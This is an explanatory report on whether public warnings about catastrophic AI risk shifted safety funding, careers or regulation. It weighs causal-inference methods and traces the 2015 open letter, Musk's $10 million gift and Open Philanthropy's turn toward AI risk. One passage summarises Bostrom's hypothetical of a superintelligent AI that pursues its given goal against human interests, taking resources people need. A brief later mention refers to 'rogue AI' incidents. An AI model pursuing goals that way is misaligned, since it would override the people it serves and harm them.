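# Has Public Talk of AI Risk Changed Funding, Hiring or Regulation?

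## The rival claims and how an effect could be shown

Since the mid-2010s, scientists, company executives and campaigners have warned in open letters, books, interviews and testimony to legislatures that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. This report calls these public statements "risk discourse". Some warn of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Others warn of catastrophic risk, a wider category that covers any very large harm, such as mass deaths. Both differ from present harms, the ones AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and lost jobs.

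People dispute both whether the warnings about AI risk are correct and what effects they have had. These are separate questions, because whether a warning is true doesn't determine how much money it moves.

The main waves of warning are these:

- 2014–15: The entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom a US think tank labelled "alarmists", as BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* recounts, warned that AI could threaten humanity, and AI researchers signed an open letter in January 2015.
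- Spring 2023: In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the letters that *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists; in May signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war.
- Autumn 2025: In October more than 700 people, Nobel laureates among them, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, according to *Pause Advocacy*.
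- September 2026: Two former safety researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the warnings that Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported.

### Four claims

Several prominent figures in the AI industry say the warnings damage AI research. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (The Batch, October 2023) that talk of extinction was putting school students off AI careers, and that licensing rules prompted by the same fear would slow open-source development. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that TechSpot covered in January 2026 that pessimism was scaring people away from investing in AI, including in making it safer. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's AI chief, told Axios that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because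 they believe AI will cause human extinction (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026).

If this damage claim is true, enrolment, hiring or investment in AI should be lower than it would have been without the warnings. Growth alone does not refute the claim, since growth might have been faster without them. The evidence against it would be stronger if the students and investors who heard the most warnings entered or funded the field as readily as those who heard the fewest. Ng and LeCun report how some teenagers feel but do not count how many changed their plans. Huang has since made a version of the claim that researchers could measure, which is that alarm may keep graduates out of software engineering just when the United States needs more engineers. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, adds that data from the hiring site Indeed show demand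 for software engineers rising. Rising demand would create a shortage only if supply lagged behind it. Huang also combines warnings of extinction with forecasts of lost office jobs, and the job forecasts alone might lead a student to avoid programming.

Supporters of the warnings credit them with bringing money to safety work, meaning research, testing or policy work intended to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. If they are right, grants and jobs for safety work should rise more after a wave of warnings than they would have otherwise, and donors' records should show that the warnings influenced their decisions. Evidence that donors had settled their plans before the warnings, or gave other reasons, would count against the claim. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders in the field, does give another reason. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* attributes the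 growth in grants to how soon "transformative AI" may arrive. This appears to credit AI progress, but public warnings may have shaped the funder's beliefs about timing, since the people who issue them are among those who argue that time is short.

The regulation claim is that warnings bring laws and agencies. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) gives an academic version, in which shared narratives about AI risk influence institutional agendas, regulation and funding priorities. If the claim is right, there should be new rules aimed at catastrophic risk in particular, written by drafters who knew of the warnings and used them. Drafts that predate the warnings, or laws that deal only with present harms, would count against it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found "little strong evidence" that the famous statements had increased public interest in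 AI regulation. They want such regulation themselves, which makes the finding somewhat more credible, although they also recommend a rival message about jobs and children. They also observe that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on low-salience issues like AI, which people rank below other issues even when it worries them. A warning could therefore lead to regulation by persuading a minister, even if it didn't move voters.

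Another claim, the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of catastrophe takes attention or resources from present harms. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) argued this during the spring 2023 wave, urging attention to today's problems, and a Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made the same argument the next month. The hypothesis assumes that resources are scarce. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* states this premise, arguing that because resources are limited, policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, deny that the two compete, since work on today's problems could also help to prevent extinction. For the hypothesis to hold, money, staff or attention for present harms must end up lower than it would have been without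 the warnings. A falling share is not enough evidence, because a share can fall while the total grows. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports experimental evidence from Hoes and Gilardi that reading about existential risk did not reduce people's concern about current harms. Budgets and legislative calendars may behave differently, since money and legislative time are more strictly limited than a person's concern.

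Some of these claims are compatible, since a warning could both frighten students away from AI and lead to a law. But the critics contradict each other about the effect on total investment. Huang thinks doom talk deters investment, while Nature's editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete, encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

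### AI progress as a common cause

It is tempting to look at what happened after each wave and credit the warnings. The trouble is that AI progress produces warnings and also, by itself, produces money, jobs and laws. When a company releases a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), some researchers take fright and write a letter. Investors see a business in the same model, employers advertise for people who can use it, and legislators find something to regulate. Anyone who compares the letter with what followed will see a strong association even if nobody read the letter. Statisticians call a shared cause of this kind a confounder. The main paths are:

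```
AI progress  →  warnings
AI progress  →  money, jobs, laws
warnings     →  money, jobs, laws
money        →  warnings
```

The four claims concern only the effect of warnings on money, jobs and laws. Reverse causation is also possible, with money leading to warnings. A donor might fund a safety group, which then hires a press officer and publishes a letter. A year later, an observer would find both a bigger budget and a louder campaign. Ng alleges something like this when he writes that non-profits can raise funds to fight "phantoms that they've conjured", although in his account money and alarm each increase the other. *Causal narratives*, an economics paper, uses a different example to show why direction matters. If depression leads people to use social media, but social media does not cause depression, banning social media will not reduce depression, however strongly the two are correlated.

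Progress and warnings can also work together. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) suggests that one researcher's resignation statement in September 2026 spread further than earlier warnings by more famous people because readers had heard of "rogue AI" incidents and had used AI agents themselves. If that is right, neither the statement nor the incidents would have had the same effect alone, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

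Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings, so showing an effect requires estimating it.

### Words, commitments and action

The kind of change also matters. People may say different things in polls or speeches, or search for different things online. Institutions may commit to something, as when a foundation announces a budget or a parliament passes an act. They may also act, by spending money, filling posts or imposing fines. Analysts often count posts in full-time equivalents, where one unit is one person working full time.

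Organizations can change how they talk about AI risk without committing to anything, and they may not meet the commitments they do make. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026, while two of its funds list grants of $240.6 million and $46.3 million so far this year. Part of the gap exists because the public database omits a $160 million grant announced in July. A researcher would find much less growth in safety work using the database than using the allocation. There can be a similar gap between adopting rules and following them. Kahn reports a survey by the consultancy EY in which half of companies were not following their own AI governance policies.

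### Randomised experiments

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who receives a message, so apart from the message the groups differ only by luck, and AI progress affects them alike. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe such an experiment on about 7,300 US state legislators. In late 2021 they worked with a think tank to send each legislator one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, others offered expert information, and a control email gave only background on the organisation. Legislators who received a story engaged 30% more than the control group, and about as much as those who received expert information.

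Engagement here meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The stories mentioned concerned competition with China and a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition; neither is a warning of catastrophe. The experiment makes it more plausible that a vivid warning could win a legislator's attention, but it does not show that one could change a vote.

For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small outlets to publish articles on approved subjects on dates the researchers chose at random. Twitter discussion of the broad policy areas rose by about 62.7% of a day's volume, or some 13,166 extra posts over the week. In a lecture of the same title, King (2019) explained that such experiments are rare because outlets choose stories to win readers, and because a single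 story may reach everybody, which leaves no unexposed group for comparison. An open letter that appears on every front page has the same problem.

Message tests are cheaper to run but provide weaker evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and had them pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best and messages about existential risk did worst. This technique only ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest may still move people, and picking a message in a survey doesn't show that someone would act on it, for example by signing a petition. Surveys taken before and after an event without a control group are weaker still. One example is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which covers a Harvard book talk in March 2026 whose audience had chosen to attend.

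### Interrupted time series

Where nobody can randomise, a researcher can measure an outcome many times, estimate its trend before a dated event, project that trend forward and see whether the later figures depart from it. This is an interrupted time series. The tutorial by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, gives the standard equation:

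Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃TXₜ

Y is the outcome, T is time elapsed, and X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ the existing trend. An effect shows up as a jump in level (β₂), a change in slope (β₃), or both. The tutorial's worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. In its analysis of 59 months of hospital records, admissions for acute coronary events dropped by 11%.

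The smoking ban suits the method because it had a clear date and the heart responds quickly to the absence of smoke. Lung cancer would have been a poor outcome to measure because it takes years to develop. By the same reasoning, the method is reasonable for studying web searches or course applications in the weeks after a letter, but not a statute that takes three years to negotiate. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also insist that researchers state in advance the shape of the change they expect, since anyone who picks it after seeing the data will find effects in noise.

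The greater danger is that other events coincided with the warnings. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month as the pause letter, and monthly data cannot separate their effects. A control series helps if AI progress would affect it and the warnings would not, but few such series exist. Trippenbach and colleagues' search data are an informal example of the method. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statements and rose only with news of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. That is evidence against a large public response, but search indices usually scale a series to its own peak, so a later spike can make earlier rises look small.

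A related technique tests whether changes in one data series predict later changes in another. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, applied it to 4.9 million tweets about AI by the public and 1,477 by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. Public attention to AI predicted congressional attention, but not when the public was discussing ethics. Schiff warns that the method can only "nod towards causation". For example, a product launch could prompt the public to post on Monday and Congress on Wednesday, without the public having influenced Congress.

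### Difference-in-differences

This method compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. In a classic study summarised in *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025), Card and Krueger compared the change in fast-food employment in New Jersey, where the minimum wage rose from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992, with the change in neighbouring Pennsylvania. They used Pennsylvania's change to estimate how employment in New Jersey would have changed without the rise.

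Suppose researchers publish an open letter about AI risk, and an analyst compares yearly donations to AI safety with those to another research field.

| Invented figures | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $20m | $50m | +$30m |
| Comparison field | $100m | $110m | +$10m |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +$20m |

The analyst credits the letter with $20 million. Suppose a company released a startling chatbot in the same month, and the chatbot alone would have led donors to give an extra $15 million to safety and nothing extra to the comparison field. Without the letter, safety would have received 20 + 10 + 15 = $45 million. The letter's true effect is therefore $5 million, a quarter of the analyst's estimate.

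The method depends on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount had the event not happened. Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, stress that nobody can test this, because nobody can observe how the affected group would have changed without the event. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together beforehand. In the invented case, they might have done so for ten years and the chatbot would still distort the result. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) states formally that matching past trends are neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold.

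The check sometimes reveals a problem. Wang and colleagues re-examined US counties in states that raised their minimum wage in 2007 and estimated a 2.77% loss of teenage employment. The same comparison for 2006, before any rise, gave a loss of 3.9%. The groups were already diverging, and adjusting for population, education, poverty and other known differences did not fix this. Under their formula for the bias, a confounder distorts the estimate when it influences both which group the event affects and how that group's outcome would have changed without the event, and when the two influences line up. AI progress plausibly meets all of these conditions for AI safety.

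Comparison is also difficult because safety is a small field and most candidates for comparison are large. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) notes that trends which run parallel on one scale typically diverge on another. Suppose safety donations had grown from $20 million to only $28 million. The comparison field gained $10 million, so in dollars the letter appears to have reduced safety donations by $2 million. In percentages, safety donations grew by 40% and the comparison field's by 10%, so the letter appears to have increased safety donations.

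If the distraction hypothesis is right, an analyst who uses present-harms work as the comparison will overstate a letter's effect on safety funding. A letter that shifts $5 million from present harms to safety widens the gap between them by $10 million, so the analyst counts the $5 million twice.

### Process tracing

Process tracing follows a single case through its documents and decisions, without a comparison group. Practitioners grade each clue by what it could prove. In BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing*, the weakest is a "straw in the wind", which lends a claim some support but doesn't settle it. A claim that fails a "hoop" test is rejected. For example, if officials finished drafting a bill before a warning appeared, the warning did not prompt the draft. A "smoking gun" strongly supports a claim, such as a minute in which a minister orders a new agency because of an open letter.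 "Doubly decisive" evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the others, but BetterEvaluation says evaluators rarely get it.

The logic is loosely Bayesian, as *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) points out. A clue's weight depends on how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, again with invented figures, that such a minute would turn up 20% of the time if the letter mattered and 1% of the time if it did not. Finding it multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 20. Failing to find it lowers them only slightly, multiplying them by 0.81 (0.80 divided by 0.99), because most officials never write such a thing down.

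This is often the best tool available for laws and new agencies, since each is a single event with a paper trail. Its weakness is that motives are hard to establish. Politicians may cite a famous warning to justify a decision they had already made, and campaigners have good reason to remember their own influence as decisive. Documents written before the decision are therefore better evidence than later interviews.

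### Counting legislative citations

A legislative citation is a reference to a warning, or to the risk it describes, in a bill, law, hearing or official explanation. To count these citations, researchers first need a list of documents. Chinnu Parinandi, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, described how one team used the National Conference of State Legislatures' database to identify 181 bills on AI, then matched them to roll-call votes. The team's data ended in 2022, before the surge of interest in AI, and Parinandi said the study was already dated.

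Citations show that an idea reached the people who write laws, and roughly when. The share of AI bills that mention the idea is a better measure than the total number of mentions, which can rise just because there are more bills on AI. A count also cannot separate fear of catastrophe from concern about present harms if it puts both in one category. Schiff's "ethics" frame, which took in 413 of the 1,477 congressional tweets, covered safety together with bias, transparency and human rights. A simple total also gives a senator's aside in a hearing the same weight as a clause that requires a company to test its models for catastrophic risk.

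## The 2015 open letter and the growth of safety philanthropy

The first wave of warnings began with a book in mid-2014, and a year later a small non-profit announced the winners of the first open grant competition for AI safety research. When the book appeared, fewer than five people worked full-time on AI alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people want), according to *An Astounding Year* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The field had two established groups, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists MIRI's 2014 income as $1,237,557 and the Oxford institute's 2013 budget as about $1 million. The Oxford institute also studied other threats to humanity, so $2.2 million a year is a high estimate of what the two groups were spending on AI.

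The steps from the book to the grants were these:

| Date | Step | Time since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | |
| 2–5 January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds a private conference in Puerto Rico, where attendees sign an open letter | About six months |
| 15 January | Elon Musk's $10 million gift becomes public | 10 days |
| 1 March | First proposals are due | 45 days |
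| 1 July | The institute names 37 winning teams | 122 days |

The letter gave only a mild warning. Its signatories asked for more research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "potential pitfalls". An accompanying document on research priorities covered loss of control over a superintelligent system as one subject among many, and noted that an earlier panel of AI researchers had been sceptical about that risk. So if the letter influenced donors, it probably did so by showing them which experts had signed.

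### The book and the conference

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had supplied the frightening argument. As GiveWell summarises it, machines that match people at most jobs might soon become far more intelligent than people. Such a machine could have a goal that does not match human interests, and more resources, including those people need to live, would help it achieve almost any goal. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that manages a factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and converts the Earth into paperclips. The AI understands what people would have wanted, but it pursues the goal they gave it.

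The book reached donors. Musk and Bill Gates both endorsed it, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*. *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, a notice inviting researchers to apply for the money, described Musk's gift as "motivated in part" by the book. The notice is more credible because it dates from the weeks after the gift, but it reports Musk's motive at second hand.

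Progress in AI is a rival explanation. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who spoke at the conference, told Wired that computer vision and speech recognition were starting to work and that this made the issue more urgent. CBN Brasil's *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015), a repost of the Wired report, also describes how Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, watched a program from the AI company DeepMind play the arcade game Breakout and was shocked by its efficiency. Tallinn said it looked like a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin. But the demonstration did not convert him, because he already believed in the danger when he introduced himself to DeepMind's founder in 2011, hoping to win him over.

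Tallinn then helped pay for the conference, together with the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). This is an example of reverse causation, because a donor who was already worried helped pay for the meeting where the open letter gathered its first signatures.

About 80 people attended the Puerto Rico conference, according to *2015*, the Future of Life Institute's review of its year (Conn, 2015). The organisers admitted no journalists and did not make the event public until it was over, as reported at the time in *Slides online from The Future of AI*. Any persuasion that weekend therefore took place among invited guests. Musk spoke on the afternoon of 4 January in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", alongside Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn, according to the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto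 Rico* (2015). The founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee.

### Whether Musk had already decided

Musk's stated reason for donating suggests that the letter influenced him. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in a statement that Siegel (2015) reproduced on 15 January in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. He added that he agreed with them and was "today committing" the money. Six months later, Kumar (2015) wrote for the institute in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that seeing such wide agreement had moved Musk to give. MIRI's director similarly said that Musk was impressed by how quickly researchers were turning to the problem.

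These accounts are not independent of one another. The institute issued Musk's statement and received his money, and it had good reason to credit the researchers because it was about to invite their applications. MIRI won grants from the programme and published its account the day before it opened a fundraiser.

The date is also less certain than "today" suggests. According to Conn's review, Musk announced the gift "at the end of the conference", ten days before the public statement. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, gave a similar account in his book *Life 3.0*, which presents the announcement as the climax of the conference, according to SuperSummary's summary. The accounts are consistent if Musk told the guests in Puerto Rico and the institute told the press on the 15th.

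The timing provides a hoop test, since public debate about the letter could have prompted the gift only if Musk decided after the debate began. If he told the conference about the gift, he had decided before the public heard of either the letter or the meeting, which rules out public debate as the cause. Agreement among experts could still have prompted the gift, because Musk spent part of the weekend with the people who were signing.

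A third possibility is that Musk had already decided to donate when he arrived. CSER (2015) described him as one of its advisers when it welcomed the gift, and he had already endorsed Bostrom's book and warned in public about AI. Tegmark's account describes research funding as the organisers' "moonshot", so they were hoping for a large donation before anyone signed anything. This evidence fits a gift arranged in advance and a sympathetic billionaire deciding on the spot equally well. A dated message between Musk and Tegmark from late 2014 could settle this.

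On balance the letter probably did little to Musk's beliefs. "I agree with them" is how someone talks who held the view already. It seems more likely that the conference and letter affected when he gave and what he paid for. A donor worried about superintelligence in 2014 could have written a cheque to MIRI or to Bostrom. After Puerto Rico there was a published list of research topics and a crowd of respected computer scientists who had said that the topics deserved study, and Musk funded an open competition to study them. (He also backed OpenAI, founded later that year.)

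### What the grants paid for

Musk committed $10 million, but the Future of Life Institute awarded less in the first round. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), he capped his share of that round at $6 million. Open Philanthropy, then a project of GiveWell, added $1,186,000. The total of $7,186,000 matches the "about $7M" that Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, said the institute planned to award over three years. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the completed round at $6.5 million for 37 researchers, or about $176,000 each. The institute may not have paid out all the planned money, or it may have counted differently.

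Spread over three years, $6.5 million is about $2.2 million a year. That is close to the combined budgets of MIRI and the Oxford institute before the conference, so the round roughly doubled the money going into the field. About 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million, far more than the round could fund.

That demand needs some discounting. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the first-round proposals were strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than they had expected from the institute's estimate. They also noticed that the institute had advised finalists to ask for less than $100,000. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the money seemed too little for the effort, and some good proposals from leading institutions did drop out between rounds. Deep learning, the technique behind the progress that had alarmed Selman and Tallinn, was somewhat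 under-represented among the winners.

Not all of the money went to research on preventing a catastrophe. Three projects tried to teach AI systems what people prefer, and MIRI's Benja Fallenstein studied how to keep a superintelligent system aligned with human values. But other grants funded a Stanford researcher's study of AI's economic effects, a project on human control of weapons, and work by Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon on systems that can explain their decisions. The total for catastrophe prevention alone would be less than $6.5 million, and an exact figure would require reading all 37 proposals and making some debatable choices about which to count.

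At least a quarter of the money went to people who had been warning about AI risk for years. By MIRI's account, Bostrom received $1.5 million for a new research centre on AI strategy, and MIRI received $300,000. The rest was spread more widely. GiveWell called the competition the first set of grants that explicitly aimed to fund mainstream academics to work on the subject.

Before making its grant, Open Philanthropy concluded that the proposals it would cover would almost certainly have gone unfunded in this competition otherwise, because Musk was the only other funder and his cap was firm. It also thought it fairly likely that some winners would have found support elsewhere. The $6.5 million is therefore an upper limit on funding for research that would not otherwise have been funded, but a reasonable estimate of the money newly labelled as AI safety.

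### Open Philanthropy's change of mind

The second donor, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), turned out to matter more to the history of safety funding than the first, Musk. It spends mainly the wealth of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Unlike Musk, it explained its decisions in writing as it made them.

Open Philanthropy's leaders had known the arguments about AI risk for years, but Holden Karnofsky, who ran the project, had been sceptical. In a 2016 post he recalled that his main question was why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had guessed that the experts had strong reasons for not worrying and weren't bothering to argue. The project began investigating this in 2014, but paused when it learned that the Future of Life Institute was planning a conference on the same subject in Puerto Rico. It sent two people to the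 conference.

In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the Puerto Rico conference "a major update". It cited the letter, which made it "fairly clear" that a wide variety of experts saw real risks worth researching, and then Musk's $10 million. This is close to conclusive evidence that the letter influenced funding, because Open Philanthropy wrote it within about two months of the conference, before making any large AI grant, and named the letter as a reason. Karnofsky's later, longer list of reasons includes getting to know AI researchers and seeing how they received *Superintelligence*, but it still includes the reports from Puerto Rico.

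In August 2015 the staff admitted, in GiveWell's overview of the cause, that they did not know whether the signatories had meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI. They took a real endorsement as a reason for concern, but they were also concerned if the signatories had not meant it, because that suggested experts weren't paying attention. On this reasoning, a letter signed by these people would have raised the priority of AI whatever they believed. A good counterargument could have lowered it, but the staff had looked for one at the conference and among senior computer scientists and found none that convinced them, so the letter may have mattered less as evidence of what experts believed than as the end of that search.

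Open Philanthropy had also decided to spend the money before it chose AI. Its goal for 2014 was to make substantial commitments to causes in US policy and global catastrophic risks, and it was ready to spend $5–30 million a year on each. In March 2015 it still ranked biosecurity first and put AI in a second group, with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. The letter could therefore have moved money between causes without increasing the total. Musk's gift might even have reduced the total, because Open Philanthropy wondered whether a field with so few researchers still needed other donors after receiving $10 million.

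Open Philanthropy chose to add $1,186,000 instead. According to its review of the year, working on the grant led staff to think that AI risk could justify a full-time post, and they began a trial with Daniel Dewey, who had helped the institute run the competition. Dewey became the programme officer for AI risk, according to Open Philanthropy's follow-up on the grants. In 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be "a major priority this year" and that the project was placing a larger bet on it than on any other cause.

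Open Philanthropy would probably have funded AI safety even without the letter and the conference, since it had the money, the goal and a half-finished inquiry. It would have started later, perhaps by a year or more, and without a list of academics who already wanted grants. This guess assumes the inquiry would have reached the same answer more slowly, which is plausible given how unimpressed the staff were by the critics.

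### A few donors, or the public?

Two donors supplied all the money in the 2015 competition. If public debate had been driving donations, there would probably have been more donors, or at least some who had learned of the danger from newspapers. Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy had all encountered the argument before the letter was written.

The people involved also knew one another. GiveWell disclosed that Dewey was a friend and former colleague of one of its analysts, that another analyst had previously run MIRI, and that MIRI's director at the time shared a house with two more. One of the advisers who assessed the first-round applications was Dario Amodei, who later headed Anthropic and helped issue the warnings of September 2026. GiveWell published these connections so that readers could judge for themselves. The connections do not show that anybody decided badly, but people could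 have persuaded one another through them rather than through the press.

*More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from September 2016, describes AI risk as an obsession among effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time) that gained mainstream attention once Musk and Hawking spoke up. This may be right about attention, but it explains Karnofsky's change of mind less well than his own account, in which he credits the reactions of AI researchers and doesn't mention celebrities. Publicity may also have helped the competition by bringing in applicants. About 300 people applied to the institute, in a field that had employed fewer than five people full-time, and many must have learned of the competition from colleagues or the news. But a research grant is attractive in itself, so the number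 of applicants reflects the appeal of $10 million as much as the influence of the letter.

### Funding from 2015 to 2026

The sums grew enormously over the following decade. They also count different things, and adding them up would produce a meaningless total.

| Year | Funder | Sum | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk | $10m | Commitment to the Future of Life Institute, of which up to $6m was for the first round |
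| 2015 | Musk and Open Philanthropy | $6.5m | First-round awards to 37 researchers, for up to three years; overlaps with the row above |
| To autumn 2016 | Open Philanthropy | About $7.5m | All its AI risk grants to that date, including $1.186m for the 2015 competition |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $665m | Cryptocurrency given to the Future of Life Institute, which also works on other risks |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | More than $100m | Grants and investments for all its causes, AI among them |
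| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $1bn | Planned allocation for the year to catastrophic risks, a wider category than AI |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $286.9m | Grants that two of its funds had listed so far that year |

Almost nine-tenths of Open Philanthropy's first $7.5 million, a total given in the 2016 article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, went to two grants. One topped up the 2015 competition, and the other provided $5.5 million to launch a centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, who had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference and signed the letter. With so few grants, a single decision looks like a trend, so an interrupted time series on yearly totals would be of little use.

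The jump in 2015–16 followed a wave of warnings, and donors themselves linked the two. The next large jump came from a gift by Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. *Max Tegmark*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, dates the gift to 2021. None of the main waves of warning came near that date, and ChatGPT's release was more than a year away, but cryptocurrency prices were soaring. Buterin may well have chosen the institute because he worried about existential risk, so earlier warnings could have influenced where the money went, but they cannot explain why he had $665 million to give.

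The gift also came before the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023. The institute had become one of the richest organisations in the field two years earlier, so a causal account that starts with the letter would leave out that funding. Money may have helped the warnings of that period reach more people, though the letter itself cannot have cost much to write.

### The FTX collapse

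The FTX Future Fund is the clearest case of money that appeared and disappeared for reasons unrelated to public talk of AI risk. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues launched it in February 2022 to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. Within months it became one of the largest funders in the area. That November, FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and some recipients never received the money they had been promised.

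FTX collapsed because customers rushed to withdraw deposits it could not repay, not because opinions about AI had changed. This makes the collapse useful to researchers, as a large change in funding that neither AI progress nor warnings produced. If warnings depended heavily on current funding, there should have been fewer warnings over the next year. Instead, the wave of spring 2023 followed. This is only modest evidence against such a strong dependence, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and GPT-4 in March, which gave people new reasons to speak, and the Future of Life Institute had its own money.

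The collapse also makes a simple comparison of donations before and after the 2023 letters misleading. If an analyst uses all of 2022 as the baseline, FTX's money inflates it and the letters' effect looks smaller than it was. If the baseline is the low point in the winter of 2022–23, the effect looks too large, since part of any later rise would be other donors funding projects that FTX had abandoned. Leaving FTX out of the data is better, but those replacement grants would still be counted. An analyst would have to check which of the other donors' grants replaced a lost FTX grant.

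### Newer money

Tallinn was already funding this work before the 2015 letter and has continued to do so, largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The biggest recent increase is from Coefficient Giving, which plans to give $1 billion in 2026, more than 130 times its total spending on AI risk by autumn 2016. That comparison overstates the growth, because the $1 billion is not only for AI and is a plan rather than money already granted. Actual grants come to about $447 million, even including one missing from the database.

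The timing of this increase fits three explanations about equally well: hundreds of public figures had called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, AI systems had improved rapidly, and Moskovitz was very rich. The funder itself gives AI progress as the main reason. Its conversion in 2015–16 still matters, because it had since built a programme that could absorb $1 billion and knew whom to fund. If the Puerto Rico conference helped it build that programme sooner, some of the 2026 money is a delayed effect of 2015. Nobody can say how much, but the share shrinks with every year in which the funder might have reached the same conclusion on its own.

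People who became rich from AI companies are another source of funding. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though not necessarily to safety work. Their wealth grows when better models raise the company's value. AI progress therefore gives such donors more money as well as a reason to worry, and a new model could increase safety funding even if nobody warned about it.

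## Whether warnings shrank or swelled AI research

The grants that followed the 2015 letter added about $2.2 million a year to safety research. Companies and investors worldwide put $25.4 billion into AI in 2015, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If publicity about AI risk had deterred even 0.1% of that investment, AI as a whole would have lost about $25 million, more than ten times the yearly gain to safety research.

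### The damage argument

Critics who think the warnings did this kind of harm rely on four premises, usually without spelling them out:

1. Warnings of catastrophe reach people who fund AI research, might join it or make laws about it.
2. Some of these people become more afraid of AI than they would have been.
3. Their fear leads them to withhold money, choose another career or restrict research.
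4. Nobody else makes up the loss.

If all four hold, research advances more slowly than it otherwise would. The fourth gets little attention, though it may be the weakest. When a nervous investor sells a stake in an AI company, someone else buys it, and when a student turns down a place on a popular course, the next applicant can take it. Money cut from a public research budget is harder to replace. People also disagree about whether a slowdown counts as damage, since those who signed the 2023 pause letter were asking for one.

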